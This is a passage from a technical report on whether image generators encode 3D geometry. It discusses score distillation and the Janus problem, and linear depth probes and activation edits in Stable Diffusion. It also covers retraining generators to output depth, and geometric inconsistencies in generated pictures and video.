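Poole and colleagues justify dropping a factor from the gradient by showing that the result is the exact gradient of a different loss, a weighted Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noisy renderings and the noisy pictures that are likely under the diffusion model. This divergence is mode-seeking, so it favours one very typical result over a variety. DreamFusion's objects indeed differ little from one random start to the next, and their colours tend to be oversaturated. The method also needs a guidance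 weight of 100, whereas ordinary image generation uses 5 to 30. This weight controls how strongly the program exaggerates the prompt's effect on the denoiser's prediction.

*Score Jacobian Chaining* (2023) derives a similar method directly from the chain rule. A clean rendering is unlike the noisy inputs the denoiser was trained on, so the method adds noise to the rendering many times and averages the denoiser's predictions.

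### From a density field to a mesh

A NeRF has a density everywhere but no definite surface. According to its project page, *DreamFusion* exports its NeRFs to meshes using an algorithm based on marching cubes, which William Lorensen and Harvey Cline published in 1987.

Marching cubes divides the space into a grid of small cubes and reads the density at every corner. The user chooses a threshold, and corners with a higher density count as inside the object. A cube has eight corners, so there are 2⁸ = 256 patterns of inside and outside, and a table lists the triangles to draw for each. The triangles' vertices lie on the cube's edges, at positions set by linear interpolation. If the density is 2 at one end of an edge and 10 at the other, a threshold of 5 puts the vertex 37.5% of the way along, and a threshold of 8 puts it 75% of the way along.

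How much the threshold matters depends on how sharply the density changes. DreamFusion starts each object by adding a soft blob around the centre of the scene, with a typical density of

5 exp(−r²/0.08)

at distance r. Taken alone, this blob becomes a ball of radius 0.13 at a threshold of 4, 0.36 at a threshold of 1, and 0.56 at a threshold of 0.1. Above 5, there is no mesh at all. None of these radii is the correct one, because the rendered blob simply fades out towards its edge.

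A finished object usually has steeper edges than that, so a solid sofa seat would change little with the threshold. Thin and soft parts are more sensitive. A high threshold can delete the fringe of a rug, while a low one can turn faint haze into lumps or fuse a cushion to the armrest. A lamp cord thinner than a grid cube can also be lost if it passes between the cube's corners. The denoiser's corrections don't guide the choice of threshold or grid, because the denoiser receives renderings of the density, which use neither.

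To reduce this problem, *Magic3D* (2022) first optimises a coarse density field, extracts a textured mesh from it, and then refines the mesh using a higher-resolution latent diffusion model. The later corrections therefore apply to the surface the user opens in Blender.

### Objects with several faces

A mesh from DreamFusion has a back, but the back is often wrong. When Poole and colleagues ran a simplified version of DreamFusion on the prompt "A bulldog is wearing a black pirate hat", they got a dog with several faces on a nearly flat body. Researchers call this the Janus problem, after the two-faced Roman god. It can also affect objects other than animals, repeating their most familiar view on other sides.

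A dog with two faces is a geometrically consistent object. Score distillation can produce this fault because it corrects one rendering at a time and never compares the front view with the back view. Each view shows a dog's face, which is a likely picture on its own.

An image model can treat a face as likely even when the camera is behind the head. Most explanations start with the training data. *Text-to-3D Shape Generation* (2024), a survey, suggests that image models are trained on far more views of objects from the front than from other sides. To compensate, DreamFusion adds "front view", "side view", "back view" or "overhead view" to the prompt to match the camera, but the words don't always work. *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm* (2023) gives the example of an image model drawing the front of a peacock when asked for the back view.

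Other words in the user's prompt can make the problem worse by conflicting with the view words. For example, "smiling" makes little sense in a back view. *Debiasing Scores and Prompts of 2D Diffusion for View-consistent Text-to-3D Generation* (2023) uses a language model to find these conflicting words. It also limits the size of the corrections at first and gradually relaxes the limit.

*Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm* proposes Perp-Neg, which uses negative prompts to push the denoiser away from the wrong views. *ConsDreamer* (2025) explains why extra faces can still appear with Perp-Neg. The model already associates the word "dog" with a dog's face, and Perp-Neg preserves this association to keep the subject recognisable.

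Other remedies change the choice of cameras. According to *RecDreamer* (2025), DreamControl samples viewpoints to match the image model's bias toward certain views. *Stratified Multi-View Aggregation for Score Distillation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to updating from a single camera, so it averages the corrections from several views at each step. It takes correspondingly fewer steps to keep the total computation the same.

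A more thorough solution is to replace the image model with one that draws several views of an object together. *Dream-in-Style* (2024), a method for making stylised 3D objects, had the Janus problem when it used Stable Diffusion, and switching to the multi-view model MVDream reduced the problem in the cases shown. But a multi-view model has to be trained on matching views, which developers commonly render from 3D models. A good shape from such a system is therefore weaker evidence of what a generator can learn from ordinary pictures.

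It is hard to say how well the remedies work in general. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Score Distillation Sampling Based Text-to-3D* (2024) checked for the problem by hand because there was no good automatic test. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) still reports extra faces in its own text-to-3D results, despite using view words. *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation* (2026) identifies biased viewpoints in the training images as a key cause and offers another way to reduce the effect.

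### Whether the generator knew the shape

Pan and colleagues conclude that GANs trained on flat pictures learn enough to recover 3D shapes for many kinds of objects. But a good shape is weaker evidence than it looks that the generator had learned the shape, because GAN2Shape and DreamFusion both add many assumptions of their own.

| What the method adds | GAN2Shape | DreamFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting shape | An ellipsoid lined up with the object | A blob of density at the centre |
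| Preferences about shape | Smooth depth, and symmetry for faces and cats | Little haze, and visible surfaces that face the camera |
| Viewpoints | Typical head angles estimated with a network from Unsup3d | Cameras on all sides, with view words in the prompt |
| Light | Matte shading from a single light | Matte shading, with some renderings in plain white |
| Consistency | One depth map for all the pictures | One NeRF for all the cameras |

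Some of these additions are odd. GAN2Shape reuses viewpoint statistics from pictures of human faces for cars and churches. In DreamFusion, the white renderings stop the NeRF from representing an object as a picture on a flat surface, but they also alter the geometry. In the bulldog example, they smoothed the dog but carved the skull and crossbones on its hat into the hat's surface. That relief is a side effect of the method, so measuring it in Blender would not show what the image generator had learned about the hat's shape.

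Still, the generators clearly contribute to the shapes. Poole and colleagues combined their own 3D representation with an earlier approach guided by CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption. They then removed the colours from the results and tested how often a version of CLIP could pick the right caption from the shape alone. The CLIP-guided shapes scored 1.4%, close to chance, and DreamFusion's scored 58.5%, so the representation doesn't produce recognisable shapes by itself. But this test measures only whether a shape is recognisable. A prompt has no true 3D object to compare the shape with, so nobody can check whether the bulldog's legs are the right length.

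When Pan and colleagues trained GAN2Shape's GAN on 1,000 faces instead of 160,000, the depth error rose from 0.756 to 0.945, even though the additions in the table stayed the same. Part of that rise may be because a worse GAN also makes a worse copy of the test picture to begin with.

The generators don't have to supply a 3D shape. Suppose a generator had learned only what dogs look like from the front, from the side and from behind, as three unrelated sets of flat pictures. Score distillation could still use it to shape a dog, because the NeRF forces the views to belong to one object. Good results from DreamFusion are therefore compatible with the patchwork hypothesis from the start of this report. The extra faces fit that hypothesis rather well, but they don't prove it, because a generator could represent the dog's shape correctly and still respond weakly to the words "back view".

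GAN2Shape provides somewhat better evidence because the GAN itself draws the turned faces. Changing *w* turns the head, whereas Ding's edits to PixArt-α failed to turn the camera. But the encoder searches for any *w* whose picture resembles the turned ellipsoid. Finding one shows that the GAN can draw a similar face from the side, which it could do without storing that face's shape.

The faces also change identity as they turn. Pan and colleagues turned 100 faces from 20° on one side to 20° on the other and used a face-recognition network to measure the change in identity as an angle, where 0° means no change. The average was 39.9° for the GAN's images and 28.9° for renderings of the recovered mesh. The mesh preserves identity better than the generator, so some of the consistency in the final result comes from the fitting.

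Neither method recovers the scene behind one particular image. GAN2Shape comes closer because the original picture is among those it fits, but its estimate of the nose's profile depends on other pictures that the GAN generated of a roughly similar face. DreamFusion uses no original picture. Given a description of the living room, it would optimise for a shape that is plausible from many sides, rather than reconstruct the sofa and lamp in the generated image. It is also poorly suited to rooms, because cameras placed at random would often end up inside walls or furniture, and the optimisation would tend to remove whatever blocked their view.

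### What has replaced the two methods

Networks that learned from 3D data have largely replaced optimisation methods like DreamFusion for making new 3D objects. They output a shape directly, without a long optimisation for each object. In their course slides *Geometry Processing from 2D Image Priors*, Decatur, Liu and Dinh (2026) list two drawbacks of the optimisation methods: the Janus effect and "Very slow!". Among newer approaches, they point to *Structured 3D Latents* (2025), which describes one of the direct generators.

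Score distillation is still used in other roles. *Hallo4D* (2026) treats it as a foundation of 3D generation, and Decatur and colleagues show how it can modify existing meshes. One method, Geometry in Style, can turn a plain vase into a pineapple-themed one by adjusting the directions its surface faces. The original mesh fixes the main parts and proportions, which limits the errors that the noisy corrections can cause. Decatur and colleagues recommend using image models mainly where 3D data is scarce and a picture can show the property in question.

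Researchers have examined a generator's activations to find out what it has learned about depth. They can compare a readout from those activations with the image the activations produced.

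## Reading depth from the activations of Stable Diffusion

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) looked for depth information in Stable Diffusion's activations while it generated an image, then altered that information to see whether the image would change. They chose version 1 because it was trained without depth maps. Their study is still the main evidence that an image generator uses a depth layout rather than merely containing one.

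### What a linear probe computes

At any layer of the denoiser, the activations form a grid. Take a layer with 16 × 16 locations and 1,280 numbers at each. A linear probe multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the results:

depth = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₂₈₀a₁₂₈₀

With only three numbers per location, activations of 2, −1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 would give 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. The weights are the same at every location and for every picture. In compact form, the whole readout is

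d̂ = Interp(W A_{l,t})

where A_{l,t} stands for the activations of layer l at step t, W for the weights, and Interp for enlarging the result to 512 × 512 pixels. Training adjusts the weights to bring the predictions as close as possible to a set of known depth maps. The denoiser stays frozen.

The probe is deliberately limited to a weighted sum of the activations, because a large network could compute depth from them itself, much as a depth network does from pixels. If a weighted sum predicts depth well, the denoiser has already done most of the computation. But a good score doesn't show that the denoiser uses the result.

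Chen and colleagues probed all 16 self-attention layers, in which each location can draw on all the others, on grids ranging from 64 × 64 down to 8 × 8. They generated pictures in 15 steps and trained a separate depth probe for each layer and step, 240 in all. Probes on the convolutional layers, which combine only neighbouring locations, gave weaker results. These improved only where the grid had shrunk to 8 × 8, so that even a small filter covered a large part of the picture. This makes sense because a patch of beige could be a nearby cushion or a distant wall, and you need to see the rest of the room to know which.

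The readout is coarse, since each value on a 16 × 16 grid covers 32 × 32 pixels. A Blender mesh made from the map at its original size would have 256 vertices and 450 triangles, and the shade of the living-room lamp might be represented by four of those vertices. Enlarging the map makes it smoother but adds no detail.

### The pictures, the labels and the controls

To train their probes, Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion from different prompts. Generated images have no true depth, so they took depth labels from MiDaS, a separate network that estimates relative inverse depth from a finished image. Nearer surfaces get larger values, and the values are not in metres. They trained a second set of probes to predict which pixels belong to the most eye-catching object, using labels from a network called TRACER.

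They then removed pictures that had sexual or violent content, visible corruption (about a tenth of the total), or no sense of depth, such as black-and-white comics, as well as pictures in which TRACER found no object. They used 246 of the remaining 617 pictures for training and 371 for testing.

Both choices limit the result. A probe trained on MiDaS labels can at best match MiDaS, so if MiDaS predicts depth behind a mirror as if it were a doorway, the probe is trained to make the same mistake. The filtering favours images whose geometry already looks sensible, so the scores don't measure what the activations contain when the generator draws a room with inconsistent geometry.

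The table gives the average scores at a third of the way through and at the end. The object score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and labelled outlines divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect match scores 1. The depth score is the root mean squared error. The figures for the network with random weights are the best it achieved.

| Source of the activations | Object score, step 5 | Object score, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
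|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| VAE | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Denoiser with random weights | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

A probe trained on the random network's activations did not predict depth to any useful extent. This control matters because, with over a thousand numbers per location, a probe might find some combination that happens to match depth even if the network had learned nothing.

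The VAE comparison is more surprising. A linear probe on the VAE's self-attention layer recovers little depth, even though the latent at the last step contains everything that MiDaS later uses to estimate it. The VAE holds the depth information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, whereas the denoiser has put it into a simple one.

It would also have been useful to compare the probe with a guess based only on height in the frame. In most pictures, things lower in the frame are nearer, so that guess would often be roughly right, just as an average face was a fair guess in the GAN2Shape tests. Some of the probe's success could come from activations that mark position in the frame, and the comparison with a random network doesn't rule that out.

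### How early depth appears

The scores rise steeply over the first five steps and barely change afterwards. In one example, the object's outline was recognisable at step 2. In another, the probe showed the layout of a hotel room by step 5, when the decoded image still looked like noise. MiDaS failed on the same half-finished images until step 11.

The layout of the picture therefore seems settled by about a third of the way through denoising. Chen and colleagues mention that another group had independently found depth early in the process in a different diffusion model, although it used small nonlinear networks as probes.

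The contrast with MiDaS is less impressive than it sounds, because MiDaS received images decoded from latents that were still full of noise, which it was not designed to handle. At every step, the denoiser's noise prediction implies a clean picture, the same x̂ that DreamFusion uses to correct its renderings. Early on, that picture is blurry but not noisy. If MiDaS could estimate the hotel room's depth from it at step 5, then depth and appearance would be emerging together, and the activations would not reveal depth any earlier than the predicted picture does.

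### Changing the activations

To test whether the depth layout affects the picture, Chen and colleagues changed the denoiser's activations so that a different layout would be read from them. To make the new layout, they shifted a test picture's MiDaS depth map by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, and filled the gap along the edges by repeating the outermost values. Then they generated the picture again from the same prompt and starting noise.

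During the first three steps, the program paused at every self-attention layer and compared the probe's output with the shifted map. With the probe's weights fixed, it computed how the error depends on the activations,

g = ∂L(W A, d′) / ∂A

where L is the error and d′ the shifted map, and used this gradient to adjust the activations until the probe's prediction matched. Because the probe is a weighted sum, the gradient at each location points along the probe's own weights. The edit amounts to pushing each location "nearer" or "farther" along one direction. The altered activations then went on to the next layer. From step 4 onwards the program left the denoiser alone, and at the end MiDaS estimated the depth of the new picture.

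The program edited the object's outline the same way, except that it changed only the layers in the second half of the U-Net, and did so for five steps.

Each of the 371 test pictures got five different shifts, for a total of 1,855 attempts. The median depth error against the shifted map was 0.63 for the new pictures, compared with 1.02 for the original, unedited ones. For the outlines, the median Dice score was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the unedited pictures. The unedited score is this high because a large object overlaps its own shifted outline. If a square object 330 pixels wide moves 105 pixels both horizontally and vertically, its old outline covers 46% of the new one.

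These are medians, so we can't tell from them how many pictures followed the edit, but they suggest that the typical picture followed it fairly well. The probe already differs from MiDaS by about 0.5 on unedited pictures, so an edit that works through the probe could hardly get the error much below that.

The comparison condition shows how well the picture would have matched without the edit. It doesn't show the effect of an equally large but meaningless disturbance, so some of the improvement in the depth score could in principle come from damage to the picture. Suppose the picture shows one object in front of an even background. If the object stays in its old place, it causes one error there and another where the map places it. An edit that only erased the object would remove the first error, which would halve the squared error and lower the score from 1.02 to about 0.72. The actual result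 of 0.63 is better than that, and the objection doesn't apply to the outlines, because a missing object scores 0. I would still have liked to see a control with a meaningless disturbance, but the outline result makes it unlikely that the effect is spurious.

*From Edges to Depth* (2026) has a control of this kind, though for a vision transformer that analyses images and doesn't generate them. It removes the probe's direction ŵ from the activations h,

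h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

and then repeats the operation with ten random directions. If removing ŵ does far more damage to later depth readouts than removing a random direction, the depth information is concentrated along ŵ.

### How much geometry the edit involves

Moving a depth map sideways moves objects within the frame, but a network that stored only where objects are in the frame, and not their depth, would pass that test too. A stricter test is to change an object's distance and check how its size in the image changes.

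Chen and colleagues tried this on a few pictures. They copied an object's depth map to another part of the layout and made the copy more and more distant. A second object appeared there and seemed to move back. In some pictures it became blurred, like the background of a photograph with shallow focus, and in one it also became smaller. But they had shrunk the copied outline as they increased its distance, to keep the perspective right, which may be why the object became smaller. They had to edit each map by hand, so there are no statistics for this test.

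The evidence suggests that Stable Diffusion version 1.4 forms a rough map of what is near and what is far in the first few steps, and that the rest of the picture depends on this map. One simple quantity predicts depth across people, vehicles and furniture and also influences where things end up, which is evidence against the model using only a set of unconnected tricks. Nobody has shown that size, perspective and shadows all follow from the model's representation of distance.

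The map gives one relative depth per location, for the nearest surface only. The probe doesn't recover the focal length or camera position, so anyone importing the map into Blender has to supply those from elsewhere, along with the scale and the hidden surfaces.

### Transformer-based generators

Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a small U-Net by current standards. By November 2026, researchers had repeated parts of the experiment on diffusion transformers, but apparently not the central part, in which changing the depth layout moves objects in the picture.

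The closest work to a depth probe is *MMDiff*, by Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht (2026). They freeze FLUX.1-dev, a transformer with 12 billion parameters, and train decoders on its activations to predict depth, object outlines and object classes. The depth decoder combines activations from four layers at four noise levels with maps of how strongly each location relates to the words "near" and "far". On NYU, a set of indoor photographs with measured depth, 95.1% of its predictions were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The figure was 82.0% with activations from only the almost noise-free end of denoising. Depth information in FLUX therefore seems to be spread over several stages of denoising.

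However, the decoders have about 36 million parameters in total, while a linear probe in Stable Diffusion has at most 1,280 weights, so the decoders could be doing a good part of the depth estimation themselves. A fine-tuned version of DINOv3, a network that can't generate images, also reached 94.5%, so a good depth readout isn't specific to image generators. Akarken and colleagues wanted an efficient way to label generated images, and they didn't test whether the generator uses the depth information.

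Ding intervened on the viewing direction, rather than depth, in a transformer, PixArt-α. The experiment includes controls that the Stable Diffusion study lacks. Erasing a random plane, instead of the one that carries the viewing direction, hardly affected the readout of the viewing direction from later layers. Erasing six other directions, which together carried slightly more of the variation than the viewing-direction plane, raised the readout's error only from 7° to 9°, although this disturbed the denoiser's output almost four times as much as erasing that plane did. So the viewing-direction plane matters to later layers, even though changing it didn't turn the view in the picture.

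The edits differ a lot, which may explain why the two results look contradictory. Chen and colleagues changed every location in every self-attention layer, aiming for a local change, a different depth at each place. Ding's edits acted mainly on the two balls in the scene, but were meant to produce a change that the whole picture would have to reflect. Until somebody tries the whole-grid depth edit on PixArt-α or FLUX, it's risky to assume that the result carries over to them. When Ding replaced the balls with scanned household objects, the readout from Stable Diffusion 1.5 was off by 14° on camera positions outside the range used for fitting, while those from PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3 were off by more than 90°. The architecture may not be the reason for this gap, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 also had different training data.

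| Generator | Type | Geometry read from activations | Effect of changing it | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | U-Net | Relative depth, linear probe | Layout of the picture moved | Chen and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | U-Net | Viewing direction, linear probe | Not tested | Ding |
| PixArt-α | Transformer | Viewing direction, linear probe | View hardly moved | Ding |
| Stable Diffusion 3, DiT-XL/2 | Transformer | Viewing direction, linear probe | Not tested | Ding |
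| FLUX.1-dev | Transformer | Depth, large decoder | Not tested | Akarken and colleagues |

### Other ways of editing activations

Researchers have found plenty of other things to change inside image generators, and some of their methods would suit a depth experiment. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, work without labels. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activations at each location as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

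activations ≈ s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + …, with most of the s equal to zero

Each direction f is a "feature", which ideally stands for something a person can recognise. For SDXL Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion, the best versions have 5,120 features for each of four blocks, with 160 active at a time. To use a feature, a person paints a region, and the program adds the feature's direction to the activations there as it generates the picture. In one test, the program moved features from a run that drew a pig into a run that drew a bunny, and the result had traits of both.

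Surkov and colleagues found that one of the blocks mainly affects composition, another details and another style. They also got usable features from one layer of FLUX.1-schnell, a version of FLUX that needs only a few steps. A composition feature isn't a depth value, though, because it may place a certain kind of thing in a certain region without indicating how far away that thing is.

*SHIFT* (2026), which steers concepts in FLUX.1-schnell, reports that steering has no effect in the last two of the model's four steps. This is consistent with depth appearing early in Stable Diffusion's denoising. Whether such edits work also seems to depend on the model's architecture. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports editing pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by adding a direction at a single layer, but calls the activations of Stable Diffusion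 3.5 "more elusive", possibly because of the way that model rescales them.

A depth experiment could also use the judging method from *DifFRACT* (2026), which strengthens or weakens features in FLUX.1-schnell. In ten of its experiments, annotators compared a picture from an ordinary run with one from an edited run and answered a fixed question, without knowing which was which. Five of the ten had three annotators, who agreed well. If people answered "Is the sofa farther away?" in the same way, the depth experiment would not have to depend on MiDaS.

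### Retraining the generator to output depth

Retraining the generator to produce depth maps instead of pictures gives far better depth maps than probing it. *Repurposing Diffusion-Based Image Generators for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) introduced the best-known method, Marigold, which treats a depth map as an image. *Marigold* (2025) explains that Stable Diffusion's unchanged VAE turns both the picture and its depth map into latents. The training program adds noise to the depth latent, joins it to the clean picture latent, and trains the U-Net to remove the noise. After training, the U-Net can start from pure noise joined to any picture's latent and produce a depth latent, which the decoder converts to a depth map.

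GeoWizard extends the idea to surface normals, the directions that surfaces face. A switch sets whether the U-Net produces depth or normals, and the two share information in the attention layers. The network also receives a label identifying the image as an indoor scene, an outdoor scene or a single object, because without it the foreground tends to come out squashed. The normals are useful for Blender because a program can adjust the depths so that their slopes match the predicted normals.

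Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, change the generator much less. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a layer's weights W alone and adds a small correction,

output = W a + W_u W_l a

where a is the layer's input and W_u and W_l are two thin matrices with few numbers in them. With this method they got depth, normals, albedo and shading out of Stable Diffusion and several GANs, using as few as 250 labelled images. The labels again came from outside estimators.

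The amount of training differs enormously between these approaches.

| Readout | Numbers trained | Are the generator's own layers altered? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Chen and colleagues | At most 1,280 per probe | No |
| LoRA, Du and colleagues | 1.59 million | Slightly |
| Decoders for three tasks, Akarken and colleagues | About 36 million | No |
| Marigold | About 860 million | Yes, throughout |

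The Marigold paper credits the model's accuracy to the scene understanding already in the original generator. This is surely partly right, but it's hard to tell how much of the accuracy it explains, because retraining can also build a new skill. A network that has learned about edges, textures and objects would learn depth quickly even if it had never represented depth. Du and colleagues raise the same doubt about full retraining, so they keep their adapters small.

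Their results give some evidence that the adapters mostly extract information the generator already has. The same method recovered only crude depth and normals, and no albedo or shading, from a StyleGAN-XL model that made poor pictures of varied objects. Versions of Stable Diffusion that made better pictures also yielded better geometry. Du and colleagues found that linear probes performed poorly in their tests, which they attribute to the information being spread over many layers. I don't think this conflicts with the earlier probing results, because a probe on one layer can find a coarse map, while adapters on all the attention layers can assemble a finer one. However, the adapters may also compute things that the generator never did.

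Small adapters don't solve a more basic problem. Marigold, GeoWizard and the Stable Diffusion adapters all take a finished picture as input, which could equally be a photograph. When they produce a depth map of the generated living room, they estimate the geometry it shows without using the activations from the run that generated the picture. A linear probe reads those activations, so its blurry 16 × 16 map is better evidence about the generator than Marigold's crisp one.

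The retraining work has since moved to transformers. *Marigold V2* (2026) adapts diffusion transformers for depth. According to *Anchoring VAE Fine-Tuning to Its Latent Diffusion Prior* (2026), it was trained on 90,000 frames from Hypersim and Virtual KITTI 2, two collections of computer-rendered scenes with exact depth. *EagleDepth* (2026) builds on FLUX.2-klein-4B and turns the picture's latent into the depth map's latent in a single update. Because both methods retrain the generators, they again leave open whether those generators used depth when they only made pictures.

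*Iris-Z* (2026) instead trains one model to generate a picture and its depth map together. The two latents form one sequence, so each can influence the other at every denoising step. Because the model learned depth from depth maps, we can't use it to find out what a generator learns from flat pictures alone. This may not matter to a Blender user, who gets the depth map with the picture. *Iris-Z* stores depth as the normalised logarithm of the distance along each ray, so a converter has to undo the normalisation and the logarithm before it turns the ray lengths into ordinary depths.

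## Evidence that generators do not keep one consistent 3D scene

A generator could draw each corner of the living room convincingly and still get the spatial relations between the corners wrong. Several studies suggest that this happens, both in finished pictures and in the activations that produce them. The methods described so far all assume that there is a scene to recover, and probes and converters return a result even when the depths could not belong to one ordinary room.

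### Vanishing points and shadows

In a picture, parallel edges seem to run towards a single point, their vanishing point. Take the pinhole camera from the Blender example and an edge that starts at (X₀, Y₀, Z₀) and runs in the direction (a, b, c). After a distance s along the edge, the column is

u = 256 + 500 (X₀ + sa) / (Z₀ + sc)

As s grows, u approaches 256 + 500a/c and the row approaches 256 + 500b/c. Neither limit depends on the starting point, so edges with the same direction share a vanishing point. For example, the skirting board, the window sill and the edge of the ceiling on one wall share a vanishing point.

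If the vanishing points in an image are inconsistent, no single lens fits the whole image. In the earlier example, two walls at right angles had vanishing points 500 pixels to either side of the image centre, which gave a focal length of 500 pixels. Suppose the skirting boards still point to those vanishing points, but the ceiling edges point to ones 500 pixels to the left and 300 pixels to the right. The ceiling then implies a focal length of √(500 × 300) ≈ 387 pixels. In Blender, the lower half of the room would need a 35.2 mm lens and the upper half a 27.2 mm lens.

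Shadows follow a similar rule. A point on an object, its shadow and the light source lie on one straight line, and a pinhole camera keeps straight lines straight. In a picture of a room with one lamp, the lines through each point and its shadow therefore all meet at the lamp's position. If the lamp is out of sight, you need at least three lines to find a mistake, because any two lines meet somewhere.

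### Telling generated pictures from photographs by geometry alone

In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) looked for such mistakes in generated pictures. They started with 400,000 photographs of living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and dining rooms, and 125,000 outdoor photographs. They used captioning networks to describe each photograph and image generators to make new pictures from the captions, so the real and generated pictures had similar subjects.

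Generated pictures often contain faint pixel patterns unrelated to geometry. To keep these patterns from determining the result, Sarkar and colleagues screened the pictures with an ordinary image classifier, trained on the pixels of photographs and of pictures from the generator Kandinsky 3. For indoor scenes, its AUC was 0.99, meaning that 99% of the time it rated a random generated picture as more likely to be generated than a random photograph. Guessing would give 0.5. They then concentrated on an "unconfident" set, where the classifier did no better than chance, and a "misclassified" set, where it was always wrong. Only 13,840 of the 315,000 generated indoor test pictures were in the unconfident set.

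Three other classifiers received only features derived from the image, not its pixels. The first used line segments from a line detector. The second used a perspective field, which is a map of how each pixel is oriented relative to the horizon and the vanishing points, estimated by a pretrained network. The third used the outlines of objects and their shadows.

On the unconfident pictures, the classifier that used line segments reached an AUC of 0.82 for rooms, and the one that used perspective fields reached 0.84 for outdoor scenes. The best AUC on the misclassified pictures was 0.82. The classifiers were trained on pictures from the Kandinsky generator. They also worked on pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, but not on those from DeepFloyd IF.

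The line and perspective classifiers each flagged about 87% of indoor pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, and the shadow classifier flagged 65%. Only 2% were flagged by none of them. The line and perspective classifiers often flagged the same pictures, while the shadow classifier picked up different problems. In one picture, the perspective looked right but two chairs cast shadows from different lights.

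These results show that the geometry of generated pictures differs from that of photographs on average, but not that most generated pictures contain geometric errors. A generator that produced tidy rooms and centred views more often than they appear in photographs would also produce unusual line patterns, even if every line were correct. Pixel patterns may also have influenced the classifiers, since the line detector and the perspective network both worked from the pixels. Simple statistics of the lines and shadows distinguished generated pictures from photographs better than chance, though not as well as the full classifiers. Sarkar and colleagues also mapped which regions influenced the classifiers most, and in their examples these regions often contained real errors, such as a badly drawn shelf. A more direct test would measure how far each picture's lines miss their vanishing point.

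All of these generators date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores don't show how often a generator from 2026 makes the same mistakes. Sarkar and colleagues speculated that more training data alone would not be enough to fix these mistakes, because accurate perspective and shadows require fine details to agree across the whole picture. *Measuring 3D Spatial Geometric Consistency in Dynamic Video Generation* (Dou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent video generators still often produce geometric errors.

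### Matching the same point from two directions

In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) looked instead for consistency in the activations of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and of networks that only analyse images. In their view, a 3D-aware network should encode the visible surface and represent each point on it similarly from different viewpoints.

For the first part, they trained readouts for depth and surface direction on real photographs, with the networks frozen. On the NYU indoor scenes, the readout from Stable Diffusion put 82.6% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, compared with 94.8% for the best version of DINOv2 and 52.1% for a standard version of CLIP. The readout from CLIP seemed to rely on rough rules such as "floor pixels are close". Such rules resemble guessing depth from height in the frame, a comparison that was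 missing from the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Stable Diffusion did far better than CLIP on surface direction too, with 58.3% of pixels within 11.25° of the true direction, compared with 64.1% for DINOv2 and 28.9% for CLIP.

The second part needed no training. The program takes two photographs of the same object and pairs each location in one with the location in the other that has the most similar activations. It keeps the 1,000 least ambiguous pairs, where the best match is much more similar than the second best. A 3D scan of the object then shows whether the two locations in each pair lie on the same part of the surface.

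The table gives the percentage of correct matches for different angles between the two viewpoints. Each network's results come from the layer with the highest average. SAM is a network that outlines objects.

| Network | 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 91.2 | 58.9 | 25.7 | 11.1 |
| DINOv2 | 92.2 | 72.3 | 48.9 | 35.0 |
| SAM | 91.2 | 60.1 | 28.2 | 14.2 |
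| CLIP | 42.3 | 26.2 | 16.2 | 10.7 |

Every network does worse as the angle between the two viewpoints grows, because the photographs have less surface in common. But Stable Diffusion's score falls from about DINOv2's level to about CLIP's. For indoor scenes, it drops from 66.4% when the viewpoints differ by less than 15° to 8.4% when they differ by more than 60°.

In photographs of chairs, Stable Diffusion's activations often matched a leg to the wrong leg, apparently because the two were in similar places in the picture. El Banani and colleagues suspect this is linked to the many-faced objects that score distillation produces, since an ear that looks right for one face can also look right for another. They conclude that the networks' representations are "view-consistent, not 3D consistent".

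They also found that a network's score on one single-view test predicted its scores on the others well, but was less predictive of how well it matched points between views taken from widely different angles. Being able to read depth from a generator's activations therefore doesn't show that the generator would represent the same room when viewed from the other side.

However, the matching test may be too strict, because it requires all the activations at a point to stay similar, including those that should change. If a network accurately stored the distance from the camera to the sofa's armrest, that part of its activations would differ between a near view and a far one. Ding's readouts also found the viewing direction in the activations of several generators. A network could therefore represent geometry accurately relative to the camera and still fail the test. Matching also failed when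 a photograph of a toy eagle was rotated in the image plane, which leaves the visible shape unchanged. The result is evidence against a description of each surface point that dominates the activations from every angle, but a trained readout might still be able to extract a weaker one.

An image generator never has to draw the same sofa twice. A video generator does, so we can check the sofa in its output.

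### Measuring consistency in generated video

*Illusion or Integrity?* (2026) points out that ordinary video-quality scores are largely insensitive to whether a video's views fit together in 3D. Specialised measures usually predict where a point in one frame should appear in another and compare the prediction with the video.

The lampshade point is at column 356 and a depth of 4 metres, so it should appear at column 331 after the camera moves 20 cm to the right. If the video shows it at column 337 instead, a program that is free to choose the depth will find no error, because a depth of 5.26 metres would put the point there. After another 20 cm, the point should be at column 306 if it is 4 metres away and at column 318 if it is 5.26 metres away. A video that shows it at 337 and then at 306 fits no single depth, but a program that compares only two frames at a time will miss this error.

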